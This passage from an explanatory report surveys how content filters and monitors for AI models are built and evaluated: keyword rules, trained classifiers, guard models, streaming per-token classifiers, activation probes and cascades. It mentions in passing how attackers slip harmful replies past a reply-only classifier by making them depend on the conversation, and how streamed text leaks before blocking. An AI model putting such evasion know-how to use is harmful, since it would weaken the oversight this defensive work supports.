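The keywords need to cover only 17 of the standard's 31 risks, while classification models should cover all 31, according to the appendix. The 14 risks that keywords can omit include defamation, disclosure of trade secrets and unreliable medical information. Few of these have a characteristic vocabulary. For example, whether a sentence is defamatory depends on whom it describes and whether it is true.

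Longer lists also produce more false alarms. If each of 10,000 keywords matched one innocent message in a million, and the matches rarely overlapped, the list would block about 1% of innocent messages. The standard includes a useful test for this kind of error, although it applies to the model's own refusals. The model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones on subjects such as China's political system, ethnic groups and history. This would be difficult to achieve with a keyword filter, because the same words can appear in both sets.

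*Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues, 2026) reports that five major services, including DeepSeek and Kimi, filter some combination of users' input, search results and the model's output. Some services sent nearly complete answers to the user's device before blocking them, so the text had already left the provider's control.

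Outright blocking may be a small part of how a service suppresses information. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that only 12 of 646 politically sensitive topics submitted to DeepSeek led to an error or an empty reply, and that most of the suppression was in what the answers left out or reworded. Omissions are harder for users to detect than error messages, because users would have to know what the model could have said.

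### What rules do well, and how to repair them

Rules are most dependable when the forbidden thing has a fixed form. A filter that searches for a password will find every message that contains it in that form, while a learned classifier may miss some. When a rule blocks a message, the log can record which rule matched and on which words. A reviewer can read the whole list of rules, and a developer can correct it in minutes, whereas Anthropic needed weeks to rewrite the policy for its biology classifier and retrain it. These advantages make rules a natural first stage in a larger system. But only people who can see the list can audit it, and users had to reconstruct the list ChatGPT used by trial and error.

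The most obvious weakness of fixed rules is that they miss paraphrases. Builders can reduce this problem by standardising capitals, spacing and dates before the comparison, or by allowing a few differences between the message and the listed text. Neither step would catch "we have about two weeks of stock left", which hints at the client's deadline. To stop messages like this, the builder needs a learned content filter, or an agent that fills in forms with fixed fields instead of writing free text.

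A rule also uses only the context that its builder has supplied. The deadline is secret from the supplier but not from the client, so the rule has to check the recipient, much as Cicero's short-message rule checks the previous message. Each added condition makes the rule harder to understand, and once a rule needs a dozen exceptions, a classifier is probably easier to maintain.

Innocent uses of a listed word are easier to find before launch. The builder can run a new rule over several thousand past messages without blocking anything, then read the matches. If most are harmless, the rule needs a longer phrase or a second condition. A rule that must stay broad can send its matches to a slower check instead of blocking them.

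Lists also go out of date as products change and people coin new terms, and a block added after one complaint can remain after everyone has forgotten the reason for it. Each rule should have an owner, a stated purpose, a review date, and a few example messages that it must block and a few that it must let through. The builder can rerun these examples automatically after every change. If the messages to let through had included a class list of common names, this test could have exposed the "David Mayer" block before users found it.

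## Training a classifier to recognise bad messages

A learned content filter can catch hints and paraphrases that fixed rules miss. To build one, a developer collects examples of bad and good messages, trains a classifier to tell them apart, chooses a threshold, then checks for side effects in the messages that still get through.

Examples of bad messages are usually scarce. A purchasing department may have 50,000 old e-mails, of which a dozen gave away a deadline. Waiting for more leaks would be slow and expensive, so builders create artificial ones. These have to resemble the real e-mails in other respects, because a classifier will learn from any difference it can detect between the two sets. If the artificial leaks are all longer than the real e-mails, the easiest rule to learn is that long e-mails are bad.

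### Manufacturing nonsense for Cicero

Cicero's dialogue model often contradicted its earlier messages, described moves that never happened or proposed impossible plans. Brown and colleagues had millions of messages from human players as good examples. To get bad examples, they damaged the human messages or had deliberately weakened models write replacements. They call these bad examples counterfactual messages.

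| Method | Example | Mistake it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Swap one country or place name for another | "Move to Paris this turn" becomes "Move to Picardy this turn" | Naming the wrong country or place |
| Delete one to three earlier messages from the conversation | "Yes, let's do that" now answers nothing | Replies that don't follow from the conversation |
| Hide half the words and let a weak model refill them | "I'll support you into Belgium" becomes "I'll follow you into Sweden" | Fluent statements that don't fit the game |
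| Let a weak model write the whole reply | A request to move a fleet that no longer exists | Ignoring the board |
| Cut a message off after "because" or "so that" and let a weak model finish it | "I moved to the English Channel because I have to protect Moscow" | False justifications |
| Hide and refill words in messages that contain numbers | "You have five armies" becomes "You have six armies" | Miscounting |
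| Hide and refill words in messages that contain "can't", "won't" and the like | "I can't reach Munich" becomes "I can reach Munich" | Stating the opposite of the truth |

The first example is the team's own, and the others are illustrations.

Half of the final classifiers learned from the general version of the hide-and-refill method. A program hides random runs of one to three words until half of the message is gone. A language model then fills the gaps without seeing the conversation or the board, so it produces fluent text with details that are often wrong. For numbers and negations, the team trained this model further on messages of the relevant kind. Cicero tended to miscount armies and territories by one or two, and numbers were too rare in the human messages for a general classifier to learn much about them.

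The model that wrote whole replies was similarly limited. It received 128 tokens of recent conversation and nothing about the state of the game, while Cicero's dialogue model received up to 2,048 tokens, including the positions of all the units.

These methods produce some wrong labels, because Picardy may be just as sensible a destination as Paris and human players also write nonsense. A classifier can still learn if most of the labels are right, but the builder needs more reliable labels to choose the threshold and measure how well the classifier works.

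### Sixteen classifiers and one rule

The team trained 16 classifiers, each of which estimated the probability that a message was nonsense. Eight learned from general hide-and-refill messages, three from swapped names, and one each from deleted context, weak-model replies, false justifications, numbers and negations. The classifiers also differed in how much of the conversation and the game they took as input.

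The filter blocked a message if any of the 16 classifiers scored it above that classifier's own threshold. This rule lets classifiers specialise. For example, the number classifier can catch a miscount that the other 15 miss. But a false alarm from any one classifier also blocks the message, so the team had to set the thresholds together. Even with only five possible values for each threshold, there would be more than 150 billion combinations, so the team tried combinations at random and compared their recall and flag rates.

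For this search, Diplomacy experts labelled 1,448 messages that Cicero had written in 11 development games and marked 348 as nonsense. With the chosen thresholds, the filter had a recall of 90.2% and flagged 63.19% of all messages. It caught about 314 of the 348 nonsense messages but also blocked about 600 of the 1,100 sensible ones, giving a false positive rate of about 55% and a precision of about 34%.

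Since Cicero could simply try again, the cost was an average of 2.72 attempts for each message that passed.

Thresholds usually look better on the messages used to choose them than on new ones. On a separate set of 362 messages, 96 of them nonsense, recall was 83%. With so few nonsense messages, true recall could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower.

In league play, the ensemble blocked 53% of messages. Part of the drop from 63% probably came from a lower share of nonsense. Experts marked as nonsense 15% of the messages that an earlier version of Cicero wrote in the same league, compared with 24% of those in the tuning set. If recall and the false positive rate stayed the same, that difference alone would lower the flag rate to about 60%.

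Individually, the 16 classifiers blocked between 0.8% and 19.7% of the league messages. Together they blocked 53%, compared with about 86% if their flags had been independent, so several classifiers often flagged the same message. Brown and colleagues found that each added classifier improved the ensemble by less than the one before, and that some simpler combinations reached a similar recall. They kept all 16 partly because the classifiers differed in their side effects.

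### Did the filter make Cicero bland?

A filter against nonsense may favour short, vague messages, because "ok" is hardly ever wrong, while a proposal for three coordinated moves can be wrong in many places. This would make Cicero a poor ally.

The team tested for this by comparing message lengths before and after filtering. The median fell by 7.3% overall but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters, so the filter barely shortened the messages that carried real content.

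The team also counted mentions of places, countries, units and numbers as a rough measure of how specific the messages were. At high recall, the classifier trained on weak-model replies favoured shorter messages, while most of those trained on refilled messages did not. The classifiers trained on swapped names favoured messages with fewer specific terms, probably because a message without names contains nothing for them to flag. A refilled message is about as long and detailed as the original, so neither length nor detail helps much to tell them apart.

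As a comparison, the team tried blocking any message that contained a word to which the dialogue model assigned a very low probability. This needs no extra training, but the messages that passed were shorter and less specific, presumably because precise plans contain more unusual words.

Length and names are crude measures, since a long message can still be dull, but a builder can compute them in minutes for any filter. For the buying agent, useful equivalents would be the shares of e-mails that contain a part number, a quantity or a direct question.

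### Writing the training data from a policy

Cicero's method suits mistakes that are easy to cause but hard to describe. If the builder can describe the bad content, a capable language model can write examples of it directly. Sharma and colleagues did this for Constitutional Classifiers, starting from a constitution that lists restricted and permitted content.

A "helpful-only" model, which is trained to be useful but not trained to refuse harmful requests, wrote questions covering each category, and then both harmful and harmless answers to them. Even this model sometimes refused, so a second model removed the refusals, which would otherwise have been labelled as harmful answers, such as weapons advice, in the training set.

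The team then varied the form of these examples without changing their meaning. They translated and paraphrased them, changed the instructions that came before the conversation, and added known ways of disguising a request. A harmful answer translated into French is still harmful, so it keeps its label. Without such variation, a classifier might learn to recognise harmful content only in the first model's style. In the team's tests, more kinds of variation generally improved the classifiers, as did more training data and larger models.

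To automate red teaming, the team gave a model descriptions of known attacks and asked it to invent new ones. The resulting data helped the early prototype, but the team left it out of the later system because the supposedly harmless examples were so close to the restricted categories that they blurred the distinction the classifier was meant to learn. The team recommends checking that each generated attack draws a harmful answer from the helpful-only model.

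Outside contractors supplied the last part of the training data, a pool of ordinary harmless text, so the team did not have to use customers' conversations. The team then fine-tuned language models on the combined data before setting the thresholds.

The best starting point was a base model, which had only been trained to predict text. Models that had already gone through safety training made worse classifiers, probably because that training had taught them a different standard of harm. For example, a safety-trained model may treat all talk of explosives as dangerous, even though this constitution restricts only chemical weapons.

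A builder could use the same method for the buying agent. A model would write several hundred e-mails that hint at the client's deadline and several hundred that discuss delivery without hinting at it, then reword both sets in the style of different buyers. The builder would still need carefully labelled real e-mails to set the threshold.

### When the classifier learns the wrong clue

A classifier can learn the wrong thing even from a large, carefully organised training set. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) trained a small output filter on 478,532 replies arranged under 46 written policies. The filter took both the user's question and the model's reply as input but was supposed to judge only the reply.

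One test of the filter used 332 pairs of replies, each pair containing a safe and a harmful answer to the same question. The filter flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, both replies in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply. Its output depended mostly on the question. Nearly all the harmful replies in its training data were harmful from the first word, so it could do well in training without learning to track how a reply develops.

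They first tried to fix the problem by relabelling about 19,000 borderline replies as safe. This halved the false positive rate but reduced recall by 17 percentage points, because the filter began to treat whole topics as safe. They then generated new pairs in which a safe and a harmful reply answered the same question in similar words and at similar length.

The two replies also had to come from the same model. In an early version they came from different models, and the filter's accuracy on the test pairs rose from 13.9% to 88% while its performance on outside benchmarks barely changed. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the filter had partly learned to recognise the two models' writing styles.

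They score their filters by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The filter in the example of 100 messages, with 47% precision and 80% recall, has an F1 of 0.59, or 59 on the 100-point scale used below. The new pairs, about 106,000 replies, helped raise the average F1 on six English benchmarks from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false positives by 38%. Training on the pairs alone had lowered the benchmark scores. The gain appeared when the team averaged the parameters of the original and retrained models.

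The benchmark result probably overstates the filter's performance somewhat, because the team studied the filter's errors on those same six benchmarks to decide what new pairs to generate. They did keep the benchmark texts out of the training data. On WildGuardTest, one of the six, the finished filter still missed 30% of the harmful replies.

The test with paired replies takes little work to repeat. For the buying agent, each pair would contain two answers to a supplier's question, "When do you need the parts?", one that gives the deadline and one that doesn't. If a filter gives both answers the same score, it has learned to recognise the question rather than the disclosure of the deadline.

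### Fine-tuning, prompting, retrieval or a hybrid

A builder can filter messages without training a classifier. One option is to use a general language model to judge messages, with the policy in its prompt. Another is retrieval, which converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The message then gets the label of the most similar stored examples. A hybrid uses retrieval for messages that closely match an example and a language model for the rest.

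Engineers at Uber compared all four for agents that serve customers. *Persona Guardrail* summarises their experience:

| Approach | Speed | Accuracy | Works on new agents | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Fastest | Low | Low | High |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Fast | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Hybrid | Fast | High | High | High |
| Prompted language model | Fast | High | High | Low |

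The table shows ratings, without published measurements for each cell. Retrieval needed a separate, constantly updated collection of examples for every agent. The fine-tuned classifier worked well on the agents in its training data but did worse on new agents or when an agent's job changed. Uber chose the prompted model because changing the policy only required editing text.

Uber chose its model mostly by weighing speed against false alarms. It wanted an answer within 100 milliseconds, which ruled out models on other companies' servers. A model with 3 billion parameters took 81 milliseconds but rejected between a third and a half of legitimate requests. The model Uber deployed has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. It took 95 milliseconds and accepted 99% to 100% of legitimate requests, though it let through 15% of a set of generic attacks, more than any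 other model tested.

Sharma and colleagues, however, found that fine-tuned classifiers built on the small Claude 3.5 Haiku outperformed the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet working from a prompt. They tried Sonnet with instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning, and with 32 examples. The fine-tuned classifiers stopped the most attacks, added the fewest refusals and needed the least extra computation, 23.7%.

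Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. Anthropic was enforcing one narrow policy on an enormous number of conversations against determined attackers, which justifies the work of training a classifier. Uber had many agents whose duties kept changing. The prompted models in the Anthropic comparison are also old now, so the gap may be smaller with current ones.

A prompted model can work from written rules or from past decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on posts from the social network Bluesky. On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, Gemini 3.5 reached an F1 of 0.60 with Bluesky's full written policy and 0.59 with typical examples of past decisions. The examples made each prompt much longer and multiplied the cost by 2.7 for Gemini 3.5 and by 32 for GPT-5.6, but they did not improve accuracy over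 the best written instructions.

Detailed rules about scope and exceptions were the most useful part of the written policy. They roughly halved how often the models flagged posts and raised F1 by up to 25%, compared with a bare list of categories.

Choosing the prompt examples most similar to each new post made the results much worse. The models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. The prompt contained ten examples of each kind of violation but only ten safe posts in total, so a harmless post probably appeared beside dozens of similar posts that Bluesky had penalised. A builder who uses retrieval should also include similar harmless cases.

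Uber found that a filter worked better with a list of the agent's permitted tasks than with a list of prohibited behaviour. With the permitted list, revised once after a study of its errors, the filter judged 95.9% of test messages correctly. With only the prohibited list, it judged 71.2% correctly, because it caught only 14.5% of requests that were harmless but outside the agent's job. But Uber took the test's labels from the same permitted list, which gives that format an advantage.

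For a new agent, a prompted model is easier to start with, because the policy will change often in the first weeks. Once the policy settles and people have checked a few thousand of the model's verdicts, those verdicts can be used to train a smaller, cheaper classifier.

### Open-weight guard models

Several developers publish ready-made classifiers, usually called guard models, that anyone can download. A company can run one on its own computers to check confidential messages without sending them to an outside service.

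Most guards apply a fixed list of harms, such as violence or self-harm, but some newer ones also take a policy that the user writes. Nvidia's guard, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026), accepts a policy in ordinary language and can return a quick verdict or write a short justification first. *RePolicy* (2026) lists two others, IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1 (8 billion parameters) and DynaGuard (4 billion).

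Lenin and colleagues compiled average F1 scores for judging replies on the six English benchmarks:

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Average F1 | Built to read a user's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 83.6 | No |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 4 | 83.6 | No |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 82.5 | Yes |
| WildGuard | 7 | 81.4 | No |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 20 | 80.9 | Yes |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 | 80.2 | Yes |
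| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 68.9 | No |

Larger models don't reliably score higher here, since the smallest ties for first place and the second largest is last. The averages also combine very different scores. Llama Guard 4, for example, scores 88.9 on one benchmark and 42.5 on another. Each benchmark defines harm differently, so a guard can lose points just by following a different policy.

A guard model may not apply the policy it is given. *AdaGuard* (2026) notes that Qwen3Guard keeps to its own categories even when the prompt includes other rules. Majumdar and colleagues gave Bluesky's policy to Llama Guard 4, which reached an F1 of 0.24 on the random posts. With the same policy, the general-purpose Llama 4 model that Meta had turned into Llama Guard 4 reached 0.44.

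Shieldstral did worse, although its developers designed it to read policies. It flagged 34% of the random posts, while human reviewers judged only 2.7% to be harmful. It caught nearly all of the harmful posts, but its precision was 7% and its F1 was 0.13, compared with 0.35 for a general Mistral model. These were social media posts, often with images, rather than an agent's replies, so the guards were judging material they don't usually handle. A builder with an unusual policy would be using a guard in much the same way, so it makes sense to test a general model of similar size alongside the guard, on the builder's own messages.

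According to *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), many guards that write their verdict as text are also much slower than small classifiers, tend to flag harmless text that contains sensitive words, and give uncalibrated scores. Scores are calibrated if, for example, 5% of the messages that score 0.05 are bad. With calibrated scores, a builder can set the threshold at the break-even point, which is about 5% given the buying agent's costs. Otherwise, the builder has to find the threshold by trying different values on labelled messages.

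### What classifiers inherit and what they miss

A classifier reproduces the judgements in its labels, including the bad ones. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 apparent errors that an intermediate version of their filter made on benchmarks. About two thirds were real mistakes by the filter, but in 19.4% of cases the benchmark's label was wrong, and in 18.1% the benchmark followed a different policy from theirs. Some cases had more than one cause. Training on those benchmarks without checking the labels would have taught a classifier many of the wrong answers.

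More careful labelling does not always remove disagreement between labellers. When Majumdar and colleagues labelled the Bluesky posts, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when two of them judged which of two models had made the better decision on posts where the models disagreed, their agreement was only 0.27. For posts like these, the label in a training set depends heavily on who assigned it.

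Classifiers are also less reliable on text unlike their training data. A multilingual version of HaloGuard 2.0 missed 4.6% of harmful replies in English but 22.2% in Hindi, even though its training data included Hindi. Manufactured examples are similarly limited because they cover only the mistakes that someone thought to manufacture. The usual remedy is to keep labelling samples of the agent's real messages, including ones that passed the filter, and to add each new kind of mistake to the training set.

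Finally, a classifier may record only a score, such as 0.83, without showing why it flagged a message, whereas a fixed rule can identify the matching words. Cicero's ensemble gave slightly more information, since a flag from the number classifier suggests a miscount. Some newer guards give more detail: *AdaGuard* lists the rules that a message violates, and Nvidia's guard can write out its reasoning.

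Such explanations can help a reviewer find an ambiguity in the policy. When the models Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 disagreed about whether a Bluesky post was rude, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. But a plausible citation doesn't prove that the cited rule determined the verdict. A builder can check by deleting that rule and classifying the same message again.

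## Giving the classifier context and running it in real time

Chat services show a reply while the model is still writing it, but a classifier judges a text most reliably once it has the whole text. A service can make the user wait until the classifier has judged the full reply, or it can show the reply as it is written and check it only at the end. By then it may already have sent nearly the whole answer, as some Chinese services did.

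The buying agent avoids this problem because it sends each e-mail whole, so a filter can read all of it first. But a chat assistant needs a classifier that can work on unfinished text, and any filter that handles heavy traffic has to use little compute.

### A score at every token

The output classifier that Sharma and colleagues built produces a new score after every token. It is a language model with one extra output, which estimates the probability that the finished text will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system stops the reply. The classifier stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new token.

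Each training example is a complete text with a label *y*, which is 1 if the text is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the classifier predicts a probability *p*, its penalty is

ℓ(*y*, *p*) = −*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*).

For a harmful text, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.3. The training loss adds up the penalties at every token:

loss = *λN* + Σₜ ℓ(*y*, *p*ₜ).

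Here *p*ₜ is the prediction after the first *t* tokens. *N* is the usual next-word prediction loss, which the team included to regularise training, and *λ* is its weight. Because *y* describes the finished text, the classifier has to learn to forecast *y* from the tokens so far. In the buying agent's e-mails, for example, "My client's line stops on" should already raise the score, since a date will probably follow.

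The system can't take back its decision to stop. Suppose the threshold is 0.6 and the scores would run 0.2, 0.7, 0.3. The system stops at 0.7, and the reassuring 0.3 never arrives. Whether a text gets through therefore depends on its highest score, so Sharma and colleagues trained the classifier to use the highest score so far as its prediction. This teaches it to raise the score only when it is confident about the whole text. However, the classifier then learns only from the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable. The team therefore began with the separate scores *s*ₜ and switched gradually:

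*p*ₜ = (1 − *ω*)*s*ₜ + *ω* max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ),

where *ω* rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training.

A classifier that makes predictions from partial text can also stop a reply too soon. According to *FreoStream* (2026), streaming filters block sensitive but harmless text and are weaker against attacks because they lack the later tokens. For *NExT-Guard* (2026), annotators marked the first unsafe token in 300 replies. Two existing filters, Qwen3Guard-8B-Stream and SCM-7B, tended to stop well before that token, probably because they reacted to keywords. *SentGuard* (2026) describes a compromise in which the filter checks each complete sentence while the model continues writing, and releases only the sentences that pass. The user sees the text slightly later, but the classifier always has a full sentence to judge.

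### Reading the reply with the conversation

Suppose a supplier asks the buying agent, "Does your client's line stop on 14 March?" and the agent answers, "Yes, that's right." The answer reveals the deadline, but a classifier given only the answer cannot detect this.

In Sharma and colleagues' system, one classifier read the user's messages and another read only the model's reply. An attacker could get a harmful reply past the second classifier by having the model phrase it so that it made sense only to someone who had read the conversation.

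*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same group at Anthropic, replaced the pair with a single exchange classifier. It first judges the user's prompt. Then, as the model writes its reply, the classifier reads each small batch of new tokens together with the conversation so far. This required no special training method, because the existing input classifier also worked well when given the reply. Anthropic paid red teamers to try to break the system, and they found fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as in the earlier pair.

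Context can also mislead a classifier. HaloGuard 2.0 at first based its verdicts mostly on the question rather than the reply, so a builder who adds the conversation should repeat the test with paired replies.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computation than the earlier pair because a larger model now processed the replies. Sharma and colleagues had estimated that such a pair added 23.7% to computation, based on 1,000 real conversations and Anthropic's prices per token. The inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and the replies about 600, so about 97% of the text the classifiers processed was input. When conversations are this long, checking only part of the reply saves little computation.

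### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running a cheap classifier on everything and a costlier one only on suspicious cases. The cheap classifier needs a low threshold because any bad message it passes goes out. It can raise many false alarms because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal. Cunningham and colleagues set their threshold to flag the vast majority of the examples from their internal red teaming.

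In the first cascade, the initial classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of the traffic on to it. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. The updated second classifier alone would have used three times less, partly because the team had made the software more efficient, so the cascade itself accounts for a factor of about 1.8.

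If the cheap check costs *c*₁ per message, the costly one *c*₂, and the cheap classifier passes on a share *e* of the messages, the average cost is

*c*₁ + *ec*₂.

Suppose a company sends a million messages a month, and a cheap check costs $0.20 per thousand messages while an expensive one costs $2.00. Running the expensive check on every message costs $2,000 a month. A cascade that runs the cheap check on every message and passes 10% of them to the expensive check costs $200 + $200 = $400.

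The cascade may miss more bad messages than the costly classifier would alone. Suppose 10,000 of the million messages are bad, and the costly classifier alone would catch 90% of them, or 9,000. If the cheap classifier catches 95% and the two classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, the cascade catches 95% × 90% = 85.5%, or 8,550. The company saves $1,600 but lets through 450 more bad messages, so the cascade is worthwhile only if an average bad message does less than about $3.56 of harm. Fewer extra bad messages get through if both classifiers tend to miss the same ones.

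When few messages reach the check that needs more compute, the lighter check accounts for most of the compute used. In Anthropic's first cascade, the lighter check's share was about 77% because it processed every message.

### Linear probes

A linear probe can replace the cheap classifier at almost no cost. While a language model reads and writes, it computes a long list of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers for every token. These numbers encode what the model has worked out about the text so far. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

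*z*ₜ = *W* · *a*ₜ + *b*, and *p*ₜ = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ)).

Here *a*ₜ denotes the activations at token *t*, *W* the weights, and *b* a constant. The raw score *z*ₜ, or logit, is positive when the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%.

The guarded model already computes the activations, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

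They made two changes to the basic probe. First, they averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens so that one odd word can't stop a reply. If 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10, the average is about −3.1, still below zero. In use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

The other change concerns the labels, which describe whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout that paragraph, since it appears once with each label. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave each token a weight that grows with its averaged logit *m*ₜ:

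loss = Σₜ *w*ₜ ℓ(*y*, *p*ₜ), with *w*ₜ = e^(*m*ₜ/*τ*) / Σₖ e^(*m*ₖ/*τ*).

Here *p*ₜ comes from the averaged logit, and *τ*, which the team set to 1, controls how much more weight the loss gives to high-scoring tokens. If the harmless opening scores −4 and the harmful ending +4, a token in the ending gets about 3,000 times the weight of one in the opening, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In an exchange that stays harmless, the highest scores again get the most weight, so training strongly discourages false alarms. This suits a stream, where a single flag blocks everything that follows.

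*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Ant Group, notes that scores are almost arbitrary early in training, so the loss may concentrate on tokens that score high by chance. SingProbe therefore weights all tokens equally until their scores have spread out enough to be informative.

Cunningham and colleagues' probe did almost as well on recorded attacks as a separate classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Anthropic had earlier found that linear probes did only about as well as a classifier 2% the size of the guarded model.

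The probe also made different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. Their scores on attempted attacks were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. One likely reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's internal representation of the text, while each separate classifier forms its own. Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than using either alone or a pair of separate classifiers.

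In Anthropic's final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes about 5.5% to a Haiku classifier. The system then combines their logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

| System | What reads the traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | One classifier for inputs, another for replies | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 |
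| First cascade | Small classifier for everything, larger one for about 10% | 27.8 |
| Final system | Probe for everything, separate classifier for about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The final system uses less than a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Sharma and colleagues estimated that the earlier pair added roughly 24% to the compute needed to run the model. If so, the final system would add less than 1%. The team measured the share of traffic passed on by running the filter in the background during a month of real use of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

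### Long conversations and uncertain scores

Simple probes can fail on long texts. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested probes for Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them buried in hundreds of thousands of tokens of ordinary code. A linear probe that averaged its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the harmful long prompts, because the code diluted the signal. Taking the highest value of a running average cut the misses to 2% but flagged 14% of harmless long prompts.

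The selected probe computes a weighted average over each ten-token window, giving more weight to tokens it has learned to treat as informative, and uses the highest average. Although it was trained only on short prompts, it missed just 3% of harmful long prompts and flagged 1.2% of harmless ones. Training on long prompts also worked but took 22 times the resources. The study covered only inputs, but an exchange classifier reads the same long conversations.

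Kramár and colleagues also built a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts a prompt with a very low probe score, blocks one with a very high score, and sends the rest to a prompted language model. The cascade sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and had a lower error rate than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. *Beyond Linear Probes* proposes a way to save computation without a second model. Its probe calculates a sum of increasingly complex terms and can stop early when an input is easy to judge.

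### Judging the answer instead of the request

A filter that judges only requests will block a dangerous-looking request even if the model would have refused it or answered safely. In *Safe Responses Matter*, Li and Zhan (2026) tried to reduce these needless blocks with OutGuard, a filter for models that take both images and text. They sorted the models' answers into ordinary replies, refusals, warnings and harmful answers, and trained the filter to block only the harmful ones.

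OutGuard reads the model's activations. A small classifier for each layer identifies the most important tokens, combines their activations and gives a verdict. The classifiers that did well on validation data then vote. This takes about 0.2 seconds, and Li and Zhan report that the verdict is ready before the final response. The classifiers add about 1.4 gigabytes to the memory that the model LLaVA 1.6 needs.

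With LLaVA, OutGuard wrongly blocked 7.5% of safe cases and missed 5.5% of harmful ones. An earlier filter called LoD, which judges requests, wrongly blocked 63% of safe cases. When Li and Zhan retrained LoD with labels based on the answers, it wrongly blocked only 11%, but the share of harmful cases it missed rose from 0.3% to 9.5%. Most of the reduction in wrong blocks therefore came from the new labels, which another builder could adopt without copying OutGuard's design.

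Both filters still blocked harmless questions that sound dangerous. On XSTest, a collection of such questions, OutGuard blocked 58% with LLaVA and 63% with Qwen 3.5, far too many for most products.

### Delay and text already shown

Even a tiny probe can slow a service down if the system waits for its score before releasing each token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements of this delay for a probe on Beam, a large model from Reflection AI. With 64 simultaneous users, the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, and the system produced 4.8% fewer tokens per second. Moving the probe to its own processor cut the loss in output to 0.6%, but the system then needed five processors instead of four. A person would barely notice the extra tenth of a second, but an agent that calls the model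 500 times in a row would lose about 50 seconds.

Stopping a reply doesn't remove what the user has already read. Sharma and colleagues cut off replies to attempted attacks at the point where their output classifier would have stopped them, and in 117 of 10,000 attempts the visible part contained harmful information. During a separate test, a software error let people receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply, so a builder has to test the mechanism that stops the text as well as the classifier.

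Late alerts are more serious for agents, which may have already run a command when the alert comes. Alfano and colleagues examined 2,828 long sessions that contained harmful requests or harmful help from the model. Their probe first raised an alert during the first harmful passage in 56% of the sessions, before it in 10%, and after it in 28%, and raised no alert in 6%. A system can limit the damage by holding each tool call until the probe has scored the whole call, but this doesn't help if the probe detects the harm only several steps later.

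Probes locate harm within a session more accurately when they are trained on labels for individual passages rather than one label per session. When Alfano and colleagues compared the two, probes trained on passage labels scored 0.84 to 0.90 at this task and those trained on session labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Session labels were slightly better for deciding whether a session contained any harm, so the choice depends on whether the builder wants to stop a single step or review the whole session.

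### Access to the model

A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the builder has to train a new one when the model changes. The builder also has to retrain the probe when the policy changes, because the policy is fixed in the probe's weights.

A company that rents a model through an API usually receives only text, so it can't add a probe. Companies that run open models can. Ant Group has released SingProbe for 29 open models and reports that it adds less than 0.5% to the cost of serving a model. If the buying agent runs on a rented model, its builder needs a separate exchange classifier, perhaps with a smaller one running first, and can hold each e-mail until it has been checked.

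## Scoring messages by how the recipient will react

An outcome-based filter scores a message by its effects. It needs a model that predicts what the recipient will do after reading the message, and a way to calculate how much each possible reaction would be worth to the sender.

### Simulating the rest of the conversation

*Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes an early agent that chose its messages by their predicted results. The agent plays a game in which two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows only its own values for the items, which total 10 points. They bargain in ordinary English, and then each enters the division they agreed on. Both score zero if their entries conflict or if they give up, which the rules allow after ten turns.

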